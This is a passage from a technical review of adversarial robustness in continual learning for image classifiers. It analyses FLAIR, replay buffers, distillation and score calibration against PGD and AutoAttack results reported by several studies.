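Adversarial training also creates a conflict that has nothing to do with where the method measures closeness. In a class-incremental network, the probability of class $c$ is $p_c = e^{z_c}/\sum_k e^{z_k}$, where the $z$ values are the raw scores. For an image of class $y$, the cross-entropy loss is

$$-\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

and its derivative with respect to the score of class $c$ is

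$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_c} = p_c - \mathbb{1}[c = y]$$

where the last term is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other. Gradient descent therefore lowers the score of each wrong class in proportion to its current probability. Ahn, Kwak and colleagues (2020), in *SS-IL*, use this formula to explain ordinary class-incremental forgetting. Images of new classes are plentiful, and every one of them lowers the scores of all the old classes. In their test on ImageNet, with 1,000 classes in ten tasks and 10,000 stored images, the final network assigned most images from earlier tasks to classes from the newest one.

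An attack makes training lower the scores of earlier classes more strongly. Suppose the network is learning ships, and airplanes belong to an earlier task. On a clean picture of a ship, the network gives airplane a probability of 0.05, and an attack raises this to 0.40. The derivative of the loss with respect to the airplane score rises in proportion, so one training step lowers that score eight times as far.

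With a step size of 0.1, a hundred steps at these probabilities would lower the airplane score by 0.5 on clean images and by 4 on attacked ones. If the score fell by the same amounts on real pictures of airplanes, the odds of airplane against any class whose score had not changed would fall to 61% of their earlier value with the clean-image drop and to 2% with the attacked-image drop.

The probabilities would not stay fixed for a hundred steps. On clean images, airplane's probability soon approaches zero as the network learns to recognize ships, so the push to lower its score fades. Adversarial training makes a new attack for every batch, which again raises the probability of some wrong class, though not necessarily an old one. Once airplane's score is low enough, the easiest error for the attack to cause may be calling the ship a truck, which belongs to the same task. The extra push on old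 classes then fades too.

This account fits Mi and colleagues' finding that adversarial training accelerates forgetting in networks trained with replay. It can't be the whole explanation, because forgetting in their experiment also doubled in the task-incremental setting. In that setting, the network chooses only between the two classes of one old task, so lowering both scores equally would not change its choice.

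To remedy this, Ahn and colleagues leave the old classes out of the softmax when training on new images, which makes the derivative zero for every old score. They also warn that distillation can preserve the bias. When they showed the old network images from a new task, it assigned most of them to the most recent old task. A new network that copies those outputs also learns to give low probabilities to the oldest classes.

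### Adversarial training without a buffer

Cho and colleagues (2025) compared combinations of adversarial training with two weight penalties and two forms of distillation. They used a ResNet18 on class-incremental Split-CIFAR10, with epsilon at 8/255 and no stored images.

Methods differ in whether they compute the protection on clean or attacked images. The formulas in Cho and colleagues' appendix show that the distillation methods LwF and LwF-MC, a multi-class variant, train on attacked images of the new task but compare the old and new networks on clean ones.

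The appendix doesn't make clear whether EWC's importance weights are computed on clean or attacked images. It describes the method as "applied to adversarially perturbed examples", but the formula specifies attacked images only for the new task's loss. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (2025) defines the weights as Fisher information on the old data, which could mean either kind of image after adversarial training. SI estimates importance from the training run itself, so its estimates probably reflect attacked images.

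| Method, with adversarial training | Images used to protect old tasks | Accuracy under PGD-20 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No protection against forgetting | – | 16.30 |
| Online EWC | Not stated | 8.47 |
| SI | Probably attacked | 15.54 |
| LwF | Clean, from the new task | 16.31 |
| LwF-MC | Clean, from the new task | 15.85 |

None of these scores reaches 20%, the highest possible score for a network that recognizes only the last of the five tasks. Such a network would score 16.30% if it correctly classified 81.5% of the attacked images from that task. LwF classified only one more of the 10,000 test images correctly than the network trained without protection. The averages therefore provide no evidence that any of the four methods preserved robustness on older tasks.

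EWC's low score came with weaker learning of each new task, as seen earlier in its backward transfer. Too strong a penalty would have that effect. SI looks much like the unprotected network, as it would if its penalty were too weak. The appendix lists a strength for LwF's distillation term but not for either penalty. The results also do not extend to every setting. In Ru and colleagues' task-incremental tests on rotated digits, EWC was far more accurate under attack than plain fine-tuning.

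Clean accuracy was about 19% for every method except LwF-MC, so networks trained with the other methods had lost accuracy on earlier tasks as well as robustness. They are therefore a poor test of whether a network can lose one without the other.

LwF-MC reached a clean accuracy of 40.24%, so it must have averaged at least 25% on the first four tasks, even if it classified every image from the last task correctly. Its loss treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, and the new task's labels affect only the new classes' scores. Training on attacked images of ships therefore does not directly lower the airplane score. This is probably why LwF-MC retained much more accuracy on earlier tasks than LwF, although the two methods also use different distillation losses.

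But LwF-MC's accuracy under attack was slightly lower than the unprotected network's. PGD caused it to misclassify 61% of the images it had classified correctly, compared with 36% for Mi and colleagues' jointly trained network. The one-dimensional example predicts this combination of remembered answers and poor robustness when distillation uses only clean images. However, this is only one method on one benchmark, and attacks are also more likely to succeed on old classes that the network barely remembers.

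### FLAIR

Cho and colleagues' own method, FLAIR (flatness-preserving adversarial incremental learning for robustness), keeps LwF-MC's separated scores and moves the distillation to attacked images. For an image $x$ of the new task and its attacked version $x'$, the loss is

$$\ell\big(f_t^{\text{new}}(x'),\, y\big) + \alpha\, \ell\big(f_t^{\text{old}}(x'),\, f_{t-1}(x')\big) + \beta\, D\big(\Delta f_t^{\text{old}},\, \Delta f_{t-1}\big)$$

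Here $f_{t-1}$ is the network before the new task, and $f_t$ is the network being trained on it. The superscripts mark the outputs for new and old classes, and $\ell$ is the binary classification loss. The first term trains $f_t$ on the new classes without lowering its outputs for the old ones. The second trains $f_t$ to match the old-class outputs of $f_{t-1}$ on the attacked image.

In the third term, $\Delta f$ is a network's output on the attacked image minus its output on the clean one, and $D$ measures how far the new network's $\Delta f$ is from the old network's. Cho and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5 and $\beta$ to 2. A variant called FLAIR+ adds random image transformations during training.

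In the one-dimensional example, the old network's gap at $x_0 - 0.1$ was 0 and the new one's was −2, so this term would have resisted the change in $b$ if the method compared the networks at $x_0$. Without a buffer, FLAIR has only images from the new task, so it matches the two networks around ships and trucks and relies on the effect carrying over to birds and cats. The transformations in FLAIR+ may help by making the new task's images more varied.

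The argument for comparing gaps comes from a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point by its slope and curvature there. With $\delta = x' - x$ as the change the attacker makes,

$$\Delta f \approx \nabla f(x)^{\top}\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the input. Subtracting the old network's gap from the new one's gives

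$$\Delta f_t - \Delta f_{t-1} \approx (\nabla f_t - \nabla f_{t-1})^{\top}\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}(H_t - H_{t-1})\,\delta$$

Computing full Hessians would take a great deal of computation, whereas computing the gap requires only the outputs on two images. Cho and colleagues conclude that reducing the left side to zero brings the differences in both gradient and Hessian close to zero.

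That conclusion is too strong, because each output gives one equation per attacked image, while the gradient alone has 3,072 components on CIFAR-10. Slope and curvature can also cancel. Suppose the one-dimensional classifier acquires a slope of 60 and a curvature of 1,200. At $x_0 - 0.1$, the slope contributes −6 to the margin and the curvature +6, so the gap is zero, as it was for the old network. At $x_0 - 0.05$, the contributions are −3 and +1.5, so the margin is −0.5 and the classifier gives the wrong answer.

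FLAIR is partly protected against such cases because it generates new attacks against the current network throughout training. PGD would search for the weak point at $x_0 - 0.05$, and the gap there would not be zero. FLAIR can therefore preserve robustness in the directions its attacks find without preserving the whole gradient or Hessian.

### FLAIR's results without a buffer

Over four runs on Split-CIFAR10, FLAIR averaged 43.64% accuracy on clean images and 18.42% under PGD-20. The PGD-20 scores ranged from 18.02% to 18.84%, so chance differences between runs are unlikely to explain FLAIR's lead over LwF-MC, which scored 15.85%. AutoAttack reduced FLAIR's accuracy to 17.02%.

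About half of FLAIR's relative improvement over LwF-MC under PGD comes from its higher clean accuracy. The rest comes from keeping a slightly larger share of its correct answers under attack, 42% compared with 39% for LwF-MC. This is a modest gain from distilling on attacked images and adding the gap term.

FLAIR's 18.42% is still below the 20% ceiling, but its robust backward transfer of −22.09, compared with −72.36 for adversarial training alone, suggests that its robustness is spread across more tasks. By the formula for the diagonal, FLAIR's robust accuracy just after learning a task averages 36%, about half the 74% for adversarial training alone. If each network's final accuracy on the last task is close to its average just after learning a task, FLAIR averages about 14% on the first four tasks at the end, compared with about 2% for adversarial training alone.

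FLAIR+ reached 22.42% under PGD and 20.46% under AutoAttack, so it must have kept some robustness on older tasks. The image transformations add 4.00 points under PGD, more than the gap between FLAIR and LwF-MC. They also helped most competing methods in experiments with a buffer, so part of FLAIR+'s lead over the methods in the table comes from transformations those methods did not use. Kim and Lee later tested both FLAIR and FLAIR+ against attacks made on earlier stages of the classifier.

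### Gradient and Hessian forgetting

Cho and colleagues attribute the loss of robustness to the disappearance of a flat loss landscape in input space. "Flat" here means that the loss changes little when the image changes. In 2023 they measured this on Split-CIFAR100 by the size of the loss gradient with respect to the image and by how much that gradient changed over a small step $h$:

$$\left\| \frac{\nabla \ell(x+h) - \nabla \ell(x)}{h} \right\|^2$$

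Both quantities rose as each of the existing methods learned further tasks. The rise was much smaller with the gap term.

Part of that rise could be ordinary forgetting. With the logistic loss, the slope of the loss with respect to the input has size $(1-p)|b|$, where $p$ is the probability of the right answer. Suppose $b$ stays at 2 while later training lowers the margin at $x_0$ from 1 to −1. The slope of the loss rises from 0.54 to 1.46, although the margin is as sensitive to the input as before. A network can therefore appear to have lost its flatness when it has only started to get old images wrong.

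The measures in the 2025 paper, gradient forgetting and Hessian forgetting, use the network's outputs instead of its loss, which removes the problem if the outputs are raw scores. In the first one-dimensional example, moving $b$ from 0 to 20 changes the slope by 20 and leaves the curvature at zero. Gradient forgetting would therefore be large, and Hessian forgetting and ordinary forgetting would both be zero.

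Low sharpness is not enough to show that a network is robust. In *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025) followed images along the path of a PGD attack and measured sharpness, the opposite of flatness, with respect to the last layer's weights. Sharpness peaked as the image crossed the boundary into the wrong class, then fell almost to zero while the loss stayed high, so the attacked images ended up in flat regions where the network was confident and wrong. A continual learner that confidently labels every image from earlier tasks a ship could be just as flat around those images, so flatness scores should be reported with accuracy.

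### Whether flatness causes the gain

The most useful evidence is an experiment in the 2023 paper that varied only $\delta$, the change used in the gap term. The experiment used Split-CIFAR100 with 2,000 stored images, and its distillation loss differed slightly from the one in the final FLAIR.

| Change used in the gap term | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under PGD-20 (%) | Backward transfer | Robust backward transfer |
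|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.18 | 10.62 | −34.28 | −21.49 |
| Gaussian noise | 36.30 | 11.68 | −29.81 | −19.44 |
| Uniform noise | 36.91 | 12.26 | −27.12 | −18.00 |
| PGD attack | 39.19 | 15.92 | −10.96 | −8.28 |

With no change, both gaps are zero, so the term has no effect. With PGD, accuracy under attack rises by 5.30 points. But forgetting on clean images also falls by 23 points, and clean accuracy just after learning a task falls from about 65% to 49%. The gap term makes the network slower both to learn and to forget. Some of the gain in robustness may come from this slower learning and forgetting, and have little to do with flatness.

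The table also shows that, without the gap term, the network loses robustness faster than it loses accuracy on clean inputs, and that the term prevents much of this extra loss. Just after the network learns a task, the share of its correct answers that survive PGD is about the same with the term (48%) and without it (46%). By the end of training, the share is 41% with the term and 31% without it. Some decline is expected because the number of classes grows, but that applies equally to both networks.

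The noise results are harder to interpret because random noise shifts a network's outputs much less than an attack of the same size, which also makes the gap term weaker. The results might come from the weaker gap term or, as Cho and colleagues conclude, from the direction of the change. Increasing $\beta$ until the noise version restrained the network as much as the PGD version would separate the two explanations. To test for general restraint, one could strengthen ordinary distillation until clean forgetting matched, then compare robustness.

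In a separate ablation in the same paper, adding the gap term to distillation raised accuracy under PGD from 10.78% to 15.92%. A further component, which weakens the old network's outputs where its features are sensitive to attack, added less than one percentage point.

Outside continual learning, there is better evidence that flatness in input space can cause robustness. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) intervened directly on the curvature of the loss with respect to the image by penalizing it during training, and the resulting networks were about as robust as adversarially trained ones. In *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021) found only a correlation between flatness and better robustness on new images, and they measured flatness with respect to the weights,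 which is not the kind FLAIR tries to preserve.

Flatness with respect to the weights can also change without affecting robustness. Walter and colleagues made networks flatter by multiplying the last layer's weights by a constant of up to 50. If that layer has no bias term, this scaling leaves every predicted label unchanged, so any image that fooled the original network still fools the scaled one. The loss stays nearly constant for longer along the attack's path, then rises abruptly.

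Curvature alone can also mislead. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, found an error in a robustness guarantee that Walter and colleagues had derived from curvature. The guarantee left out the slope of the loss on the assumption that training brings it to zero, but training does this only for the average over all examples, and the slope for a single example can remain. In Opazo's counterexample, the loss rose more than 210 times as much as the guarantee allowed. The classifier with $b = 20$ is a simpler case of the same problem, since its margin has no curvature but still changes sign within 0.1.

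Opazo also shows that two sets of last-layer weights can produce identical predictions but very different values of the flatness measure. Training to reduce that measure then changes the two networks' predictions differently, so any benefit may not come from flatness as a property of the classifier. The slope of the loss with respect to the image depends only on what the classifier predicts, so it does not have this defect.

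Whether flatness explains FLAIR's gain depends on the scale at which one measures it. If a network classifies an image correctly by a clear margin and its outputs barely change anywhere within epsilon, it is robust on that image by definition. The gap term works at roughly this scale, because it compares outputs on clean images with outputs on images attacked at the full 8/255. The gradient and Hessian describe the network only very close to the image, and they can change while the gap stays the same, as the case with a slope of 60 showed. The evidence favours the gap at the scale of the attack as the cause of FLAIR's gain, with gradient and Hessian forgetting as symptoms that often accompany it.

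*Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) tested three add-on modules for continual learners, and the one that smooths the network's behaviour around each input gave the most consistent gains. In most cases the modules improved robustness while clean performance stayed competitive or improved. They also reduced forgetting, so smoothing again coincided with better memory.

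## Replay and the size of the buffer

With replay, adversarial training can use real images of the old classes. At every update, the training program generates new attacks on the stored images, so it keeps correcting weaknesses that later tasks create around them. Replay is also much faster than retraining on everything. Mi and colleagues report in their *Supplementary Materials* that an epoch of adversarial training takes 356 seconds with ER and 1,787 seconds with joint training.

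A small buffer makes robustness on old classes hard to preserve because it holds so few old images. When the last task of Split-CIFAR10 begins, a buffer of 200 holds about 25 images of each old class, compared with the 5,000 per class that the network originally trained on. If the buffer batches are as large as the batches of new images, each new image appears 50 times during the task and each stored image about 2,500 times. The network can learn to withstand attacks on the 25 stored images of birds, for example, without becoming robust on other images of birds.

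### Four replay methods with adversarial training

Mi and colleagues added adversarial training (AT) to four replay methods on Split-CIFAR10. Without it, no replay model kept more than 1.51% accuracy under PGD-20. The last three columns of the table refer to models trained with AT.

| Method (stored images) | Class-incremental, clean, without AT (%) | Class-incremental, clean, with AT (%) | Class-incremental, PGD-20 (%) | Class-incremental forgetting under PGD-20 | Task-incremental, PGD-20 (%) |
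|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ER (200) | 48.80 | 28.18 | 17.86 | 69.58 | 44.30 |
| ER (5,120) | 83.34 | 61.88 | 27.28 | 41.66 | 56.59 |
| DER (200) | 62.71 | 35.79 | 16.44 | 52.84 | 39.52 |
| DER (5,120) | 83.99 | 56.58 | 23.26 | 45.06 | 53.66 |
| DER++ (200) | 65.55 | 45.43 | 14.46 | 35.09 | 36.82 |
| DER++ (5,120) | 85.74 | 68.67 | 26.95 | 27.68 | 54.26 |
| X-DER (200) | 60.96 | 34.04 | 16.82 | 27.84 | 60.83 |
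| X-DER (5,120) | 69.93 | 34.29 | 19.24 | 38.79 | 64.11 |
| Joint training | 91.81 | 79.33 | 50.93 | – | 74.63 |

A larger buffer makes every method more accurate under attack, but it improves clean accuracy much more. For ER, increasing the buffer from 200 to 5,120 images closes about two thirds of the gap to joint training on clean images but only 28% of the gap under attack. Clean accuracy rises by 33.70 points and accuracy under attack by 9.42, so an attack can still cause errors on most of the images that the larger buffer helps the model classify correctly.

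With 200 stored images, 63% of ER's correct answers remain correct under PGD, about the same share as for joint training. This is probably because most of those answers come from the newest task, for which the network has 10,000 training images. With 5,120 stored images, more of the correct answers come from old classes, and the share that remains correct under PGD falls to 44%.

A network that recognizes only the last task can average at most 20%, and with the small buffer none of the four methods reaches that level. ER has the highest average of the four and also forgets the most. By the formula for the diagonal, its accuracy under attack averages about 74% just after it learns a task, against about 42% for DER++ and 39% for X-DER. Mi and colleagues conclude that DER, DER++ and X-DER are more stable but struggle to learn new tasks. Shorter training may be part of the reason for X-DER, since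 the *Supplementary Materials* list 10 epochs per task for it and 50 for the other three.

The ranking of the methods changes in the task-incremental setting, where X-DER with a buffer of 200 images scores 60.83% under attack, more than ER with 5,120. The classifier doesn't have to choose between old and new classes in this setting, so a method that still separates the two classes in each old pair does well even if it ranks old classes poorly against new ones.

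### Larger gradients from attacked images

Mi and colleagues give two reasons why replay falls so far short of joint training. One is that training on attacked images strengthens the push on old classes described in the section on weight penalties. When they trained with ER and 200 stored images, the size of the loss gradient with respect to the output scores was consistently larger for attacked images than for clean ones. They found the push strongest early in training.

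The size of the whole gradient doesn't show which classes training pushes down. Suppose the network gives an attacked image of a ship a probability of 0.5 for ship and 0.5 for one other class. The gradient is −0.5 for ship and 0.5 for the other class, so its length is 0.71 whether the other class is airplane, which is old, or truck, which belongs to the same task as ship. Attacks are designed to raise the loss, so they should produce larger gradients even when training doesn't push down any old class.

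A more direct measure would be the total probability that the classifier assigns to old classes when given attacked images. Kwon and Kim plot something close to this, the rate at which attacks on new images make the classifier predict old classes. But they treat a higher rate as proof that their method avoids such attacks, so it is unclear what the plot measures.

### Gradient obfuscation or overfitting

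The other reason Mi and colleagues give is gradient obfuscation. They compared the gradient directions of ER with those of a jointly trained robust network using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarities they plot rise with buffer size but are no higher than about 0.4. In their explanation, the network overfits the few stored images, its gradients become biased, and the attacks it generates during training are less useful.

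Two classifiers can have different gradients without either gradient being misleading. The two-input classifier used earlier has the score $2x_1 - 3x_2$. A classifier with the score $3x_1 + 2x_2$ has a gradient perpendicular to that of the first, since $2 \times 3 - 3 \times 2 = 0$, so their cosine similarity is 0. The two classifiers have different weaknesses, and FGSM finds the most damaging permitted change for each. A useful control would be the gradient similarity between two joint models trained from different random starts, because that may also be well below 1.

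Obfuscation in the usual sense should show up as a gap between PGD and AutoAttack, which includes an attack that uses no gradients. In the class-incremental setting there is hardly any gap:

| ER with adversarial training | Stored images | PGD-20 (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split-CIFAR10 | 200 | 17.86 | 16.94 |
| Split-CIFAR10 | 5,120 | 27.28 | 26.69 |
| Split-CIFAR100 | 500 | 5.66 | 5.54 |
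| Split-CIFAR100 | 2,000 | 7.20 | 7.01 |

Cho and colleagues found the same for ER with 2,000 images on Split-CIFAR10, with 24.23% under PGD and 23.85% under AutoAttack.

However, one result in the *Supplementary Materials* report suggests the opposite. The report uses RayS, an attack that only queries the classifier, on models trained with TRADES. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that learns the labels from clean images and penalizes differences between the outputs on clean and attacked versions. With 200 stored images on Split-CIFAR10, the "defense success rate" under RayS is 7.55%, while accuracy under AutoAttack is 15.53%. If both are accuracies on the same images, RayS fooled the model on many images that AutoAttack could not. The other seven comparisons differ by at most about four points in either direction. Rerunning RayS on that model would show whether the low score is real.

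*Towards Adversarially Robust Continual Learning* shows a much clearer warning sign of obfuscation. Its adversarially trained iCaRL, with 2,000 stored images, keeps 36.83% accuracy under PGD and 16.71% under AutoAttack. PGD took only seven steps, which explains part of the 20-point gap but probably not all of it. Cho and colleagues' version of the same combination scores 27.29% under PGD and 25.87% under AutoAttack, so a small buffer doesn't inevitably cause obfuscation.

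Overfitting is the better explanation for ER. It explains the low accuracy under both PGD and AutoAttack, and the improvement with more stored images. It also predicts that the network should withstand attacks on the stored images far better than attacks on test images of the same classes, which researchers could easily check. If so, the remedy is more varied old data, and the scores under PGD are roughly right.

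### Calibrating the scores

Mi and colleagues' own method has a part for each of their two diagnoses. Against the push on old classes, they shift the scores during training. If $h_i$ is the score for class $i$ and $n_i$ the number of examples of that class, the loss uses

$$h'_i = h_i - v_i, \qquad v_i = -\log\frac{n_i}{\sum_j n_j} - \alpha_i$$

where $\alpha_i$ is a setting that adjusts the shift further. Rare classes get a larger $v_i$, so the loss treats their scores as lower than they are. With 25 stored images of each old class and 5,000 of each new one, the difference in $v$ is $\log(5000/25) \approx 5.3$, even before $\alpha$, which multiplies the odds against an old class by 200.

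If the classifier gives an attacked image of a ship a probability of 0.60 for ship and 0.40 for airplane, the shift lowers the airplane probability used in the loss to 0.003, so training barely lowers airplane's score. For a stored airplane image with the probabilities reversed, the shift raises the ship probability from 0.40 to 0.993, so training lowers ship's score and raises airplane's about two and a half times as strongly as it would without the shift. The classifier doesn't apply the shift at test time, so the old classes keep the benefit.

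X-DER does something similar in an extreme form by masking old classes when it trains on new images. Mi and colleagues argue that a margin this wide keeps the network from learning new classes. Their networks also have outputs for all ten classes from the start, and a further adjustment, the "future prior", gives the classes that have not arrived yet the average shift of the classes seen so far.

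### Choosing what to store

The other part of the method chooses which images go into the buffer. Adversarial training already runs a ten-step PGD attack on every image, so the program can count the steps, $k$, that the attack needs to fool the network. It then picks at random among the images with $k$ below 5. The idea is that easily attacked images lie close to the current decision boundary and represent their class badly.

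To see what each part contributes, Mi and colleagues added them one by one to ER with TRADES, using 200 stored images on Split-CIFAR10.

| Parts added | Class-incremental, clean (%) | Clean forgetting | Class-incremental, PGD-20 (%) | Forgetting under PGD-20 | Task-incremental, PGD-20 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.42 | 77.25 | 15.72 | 64.95 | 51.33 |
| Calibration | 37.88 | 21.76 | 18.58 | 21.77 | 53.64 |
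| Calibration and selection | 37.45 | 10.29 | 19.81 | 9.61 | 55.71 |
| Calibration, selection and future prior | 43.34 | 33.40 | 19.85 | 30.78 | 59.41 |

Calibration accounts for most of the improvement in the class-incremental setting. Much of this improvement may have little to do with attacks, because the same correction helps with ordinary class imbalance. When $\alpha$ is zero, the calibration uses only the class counts, and clean accuracy already rises from 22.42% to 38.85%. Applying the same calibration to ER without adversarial training would show how much of the benefit is specific to attacked images.

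Adding selection to calibration raises accuracy under attack by 1.23 points, which is less than the spread between runs. Selection alone raises accuracy from 51.33% to 59.50% in the task-incremental setting, as much as the complete method does, but it doesn't help in the class-incremental setting, where accuracy under PGD is 15.50% with it and 15.72% without it.

The *Supplementary Materials* show that a much looser rule works just as well. Excluding only the images that fool the network at all ten steps gives 59.88%, while the strictest rule, which admits only images that never fool it, gives 56.92%. The benefit therefore seems to come from leaving out the images that always fool the network, which probably include many that it gets wrong even without an attack. There is no sign that the images hardest to attack are the best ones to keep.

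### Where the method gains little

The size of the improvement depends on the starting model. In the table below, the ceiling is the highest score possible for a network that recognizes only the last task.

| Benchmark (stored images) | Replay with | AutoAttack, without the method (%) | AutoAttack, with the method (%) | Ceiling (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split-CIFAR10 (200) | Standard adversarial training | 16.94 | 18.16 | 20 |
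| Split-CIFAR10 (200) | TRADES | 15.53 | 18.35 | 20 |
| Split-CIFAR10 (5,120) | Standard adversarial training | 26.69 | 30.49 | 20 |
| Split-CIFAR10 (5,120) | TRADES | 16.18 | 21.98 | 20 |
| Split-CIFAR100 (500) | Standard adversarial training | 5.54 | 6.68 | 10 |
| Split-CIFAR100 (2,000) | TRADES | 5.01 | 11.02 | 10 |
| Split-TinyImageNet (200) | TRADES | 1.92 | 2.05 | 10 |
| Split-TinyImageNet (5,120) | TRADES | 2.21 | 2.79 | 10 |

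On Split-TinyImageNet, a buffer of 200 holds one image per class, and the method makes almost no difference. When Mi and colleagues combined it with X-DER and with two other ways of choosing stored images, GSS and ASER, class-incremental accuracy under PGD rose by less than one point in each case, although clean accuracy rose by 5 to 10 points.

The largest reductions in forgetting are relative to ER with TRADES, a weak baseline. With 5,120 stored images, its clean accuracy is 20.36%, no better than with 200 and about the same as that of a network that could classify only the last task. Cho and colleagues reached 40.29% by training with TRADES on the new images and 2,000 stored ones. Tuning may explain the difference, so the improvement over standard adversarial training is a more reliable measure of the method's benefit.

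Clean accuracy for that combination is uncertain. With 200 images, the paper gives 35.68% and the *Supplementary Materials* 47.70% for what appears to be the same experiment, though accuracy under PGD hardly differs (18.40% and 18.20%). With a vision transformer in place of the ResNet18 and 200 stored images, however, the method raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 17.71% to 30.24%, which is well above the ceiling and as good as the ResNet18 with 5,120 images.

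### Replay methods with 2,000 stored images

Cho and colleagues compared a wider range of methods, all with adversarial training and 2,000 stored images. The method in the first row mixes the stored images into the new data with no other protection.

| Method | CIFAR10, clean (%) | CIFAR10, PGD-20 (%) | CIFAR10, AutoAttack (%) | CIFAR10, robust backward transfer | CIFAR100, AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
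| Stored images only | 52.73 | 24.34 | 23.86 | −59.35 | 7.20 |
| ER | 52.03 | 24.23 | 23.85 | −58.04 | 6.82 |
| ER-ACE | 62.93 | 20.17 | 19.57 | −23.05 | 6.74 |
| DER++ | 27.75 | 16.27 | 16.02 | −70.53 | 6.95 |
| iCaRL | 57.78 | 27.29 | 25.87 | −13.51 | 8.20 |
| LUCIR | 62.90 | 29.23 | 26.12 | −30.71 | 7.74 |
| TABA | 59.94 | 25.31 | 24.18 | −18.75 | 7.16 |
| FLAIR | 63.81 | 30.28 | 27.65 | −12.08 | 13.45 |
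| FLAIR+ | 61.29 | 33.35 | 30.06 | −12.49 | 14.43 |

ER-ACE leaves old classes out of the loss for new images, so it can be used to test the effect of removing the push on those classes. It beats ER by almost 11 points on clean images but does worse under attack. Its robust backward transfer is much better, but it learns each new task less robustly, averaging about 39% under PGD just after learning, compared with 71% for ER. On Split-SVHN, it beats ER under attack as well, by 27.26% to 21.00%. Removing the push clearly protects clean accuracy on old classes, but it doesn't reliably make the classifier more robust.

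In this table, the methods that clearly beat ER under attack on Split-CIFAR10 all use distillation. LUCIR matches the old and new networks' internal features on attacked images and keeps a margin between old and new classes. iCaRL compares the networks' outputs on clean images, and FLAIR compares them on attacked ones. MART also beats ER, without distillation. It is a form of adversarial training that gives extra weight to images the network classifies with low confidence, and it scored 28.26% under PGD and 26.09% under AutoAttack with the same number of stored images. A good distillation loss can improve robustness more than extra storage does. With 500 images, FLAIR reaches 25.36% under PGD and iCaRL 24.41%, both slightly above ER with 2,000.

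FLAIR's lead is largest on Split-CIFAR100, but random image transformations remove most of it. With them, iCaRL's accuracy under AutoAttack rises from 8.20% to 13.61%, close to FLAIR+ at 14.43%. This also fits the overfitting explanation, since the transformations make a small set of images more varied. However, ER's accuracy under AutoAttack on the same benchmark falls slightly with the transformations, from 6.82% to 6.50%.

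### Checking the two studies against each other

Both studies tested ER and DER++ on Split-CIFAR10 with a ResNet18, an epsilon of 8/255 and 50 epochs per task, so their results should form a single series when arranged by buffer size.

| Stored images | Study | ER, clean (%) | ER, PGD-20 (%) | DER++, clean (%) | DER++, PGD-20 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Mi and colleagues | 28.18 | 17.86 | 45.43 | 14.46 |
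| 500 | Cho and colleagues | 32.77 | 17.99 | 24.63 | 16.24 |
| 2,000 | Cho and colleagues | 52.03 | 24.23 | 27.75 | 16.27 |
| 5,120 | Mi and colleagues | 61.88 | 27.28 | 68.67 | 26.95 |

ER's accuracy under attack rises steadily with buffer size, by about two points on average for each doubling. At that rate, storing all 40,000 old images would give only about 33%, far below the 50.93% for joint training. Either the gains become larger as the buffer approaches the full dataset, or something else about learning in sequence limits robustness. One run of ER with every old image stored would show which is true.

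Reported clean accuracies for DER++ disagree. In Cho and colleagues' experiments, its accuracy is only slightly above that of a network that remembers only the last task, and storing 2,000 images helps hardly more than storing 500. Kwon and Kim's results support the higher figures. They used a weaker attack in training, and their DER++ reached a clean accuracy of 50.51% with 200 stored images and 61.59% with 500.

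Some of the settings differ, including the weights that DER++ gives to matching the stored scores ($\alpha$) and to learning the correct labels ($\beta$). These settings come from the two studies' appendices:

| DER++ setting | Mi and colleagues | Cho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on stored scores ($\alpha$) | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Weight on labels ($\beta$) | 0.5 with 200 images, 1.0 with 5,120 | 0.5 |
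| Starting learning rate | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Batch size | 32 | 64 |
| Learning rate schedule | Not stated | Divided by 10 at epochs 24, 31 and 40 |

The lower $\alpha$ is consistent with Cho and colleagues' DER++ learning new tasks well but forgetting them, while Mi and colleagues' version learns less and keeps more. But a weak score-matching term can't be the whole explanation. Without that term, DER++ is ER with a different weight on the stored images, and Cho and colleagues' ER reached 52.03%. Cho and colleagues also say they searched over weights of 0, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 for every method. That list doesn't include 0.1, so DER++ may have had less tuning than FLAIR.

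The stored scores are another possible cause. Both studies compare them with the network's scores on a newly attacked image, but neither specifies whether the stored scores come from the clean image or an attacked one. Matching scores from a clean image of a bird trains the network to give the same answer under attack. But if the scores come from an attacked image that the network classified as a cat, matching them trains it to answer "cat" while the label term trains it to answer "bird".

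The problem doesn't affect every dataset. In Cho and colleagues' results, DER++ has lower clean accuracy than ER on Split-CIFAR10 and Split-SVHN, where each task has two classes, but higher accuracy on Split-CIFAR100 and Split-TinyImageNet. Running their code with both kinds of stored scores and with Mi and colleagues' weights would help find the cause. Until then, Cho and colleagues' Split-CIFAR10 results are not good evidence that DER++ is unsuited to adversarial training.

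### Earlier ways to make up for missing data

Researchers had recognized the shortage of old images before either study. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Queried Unlabeled Data Improves and Robustifies Class-Incremental Learning*, gave an early account of networks forgetting robustness. They stored as few as ten images per class and used them as anchors to search a large public collection for similar unlabelled images. Distillation on these images then kept the new network's outputs or features close to the old network's. The method avoids LwF's reliance on images of unrelated new classes. But it needs a suitable collection, and Mi and colleagues note that the main one used, with 80 million small images, has since been withdrawn over privacy concerns.

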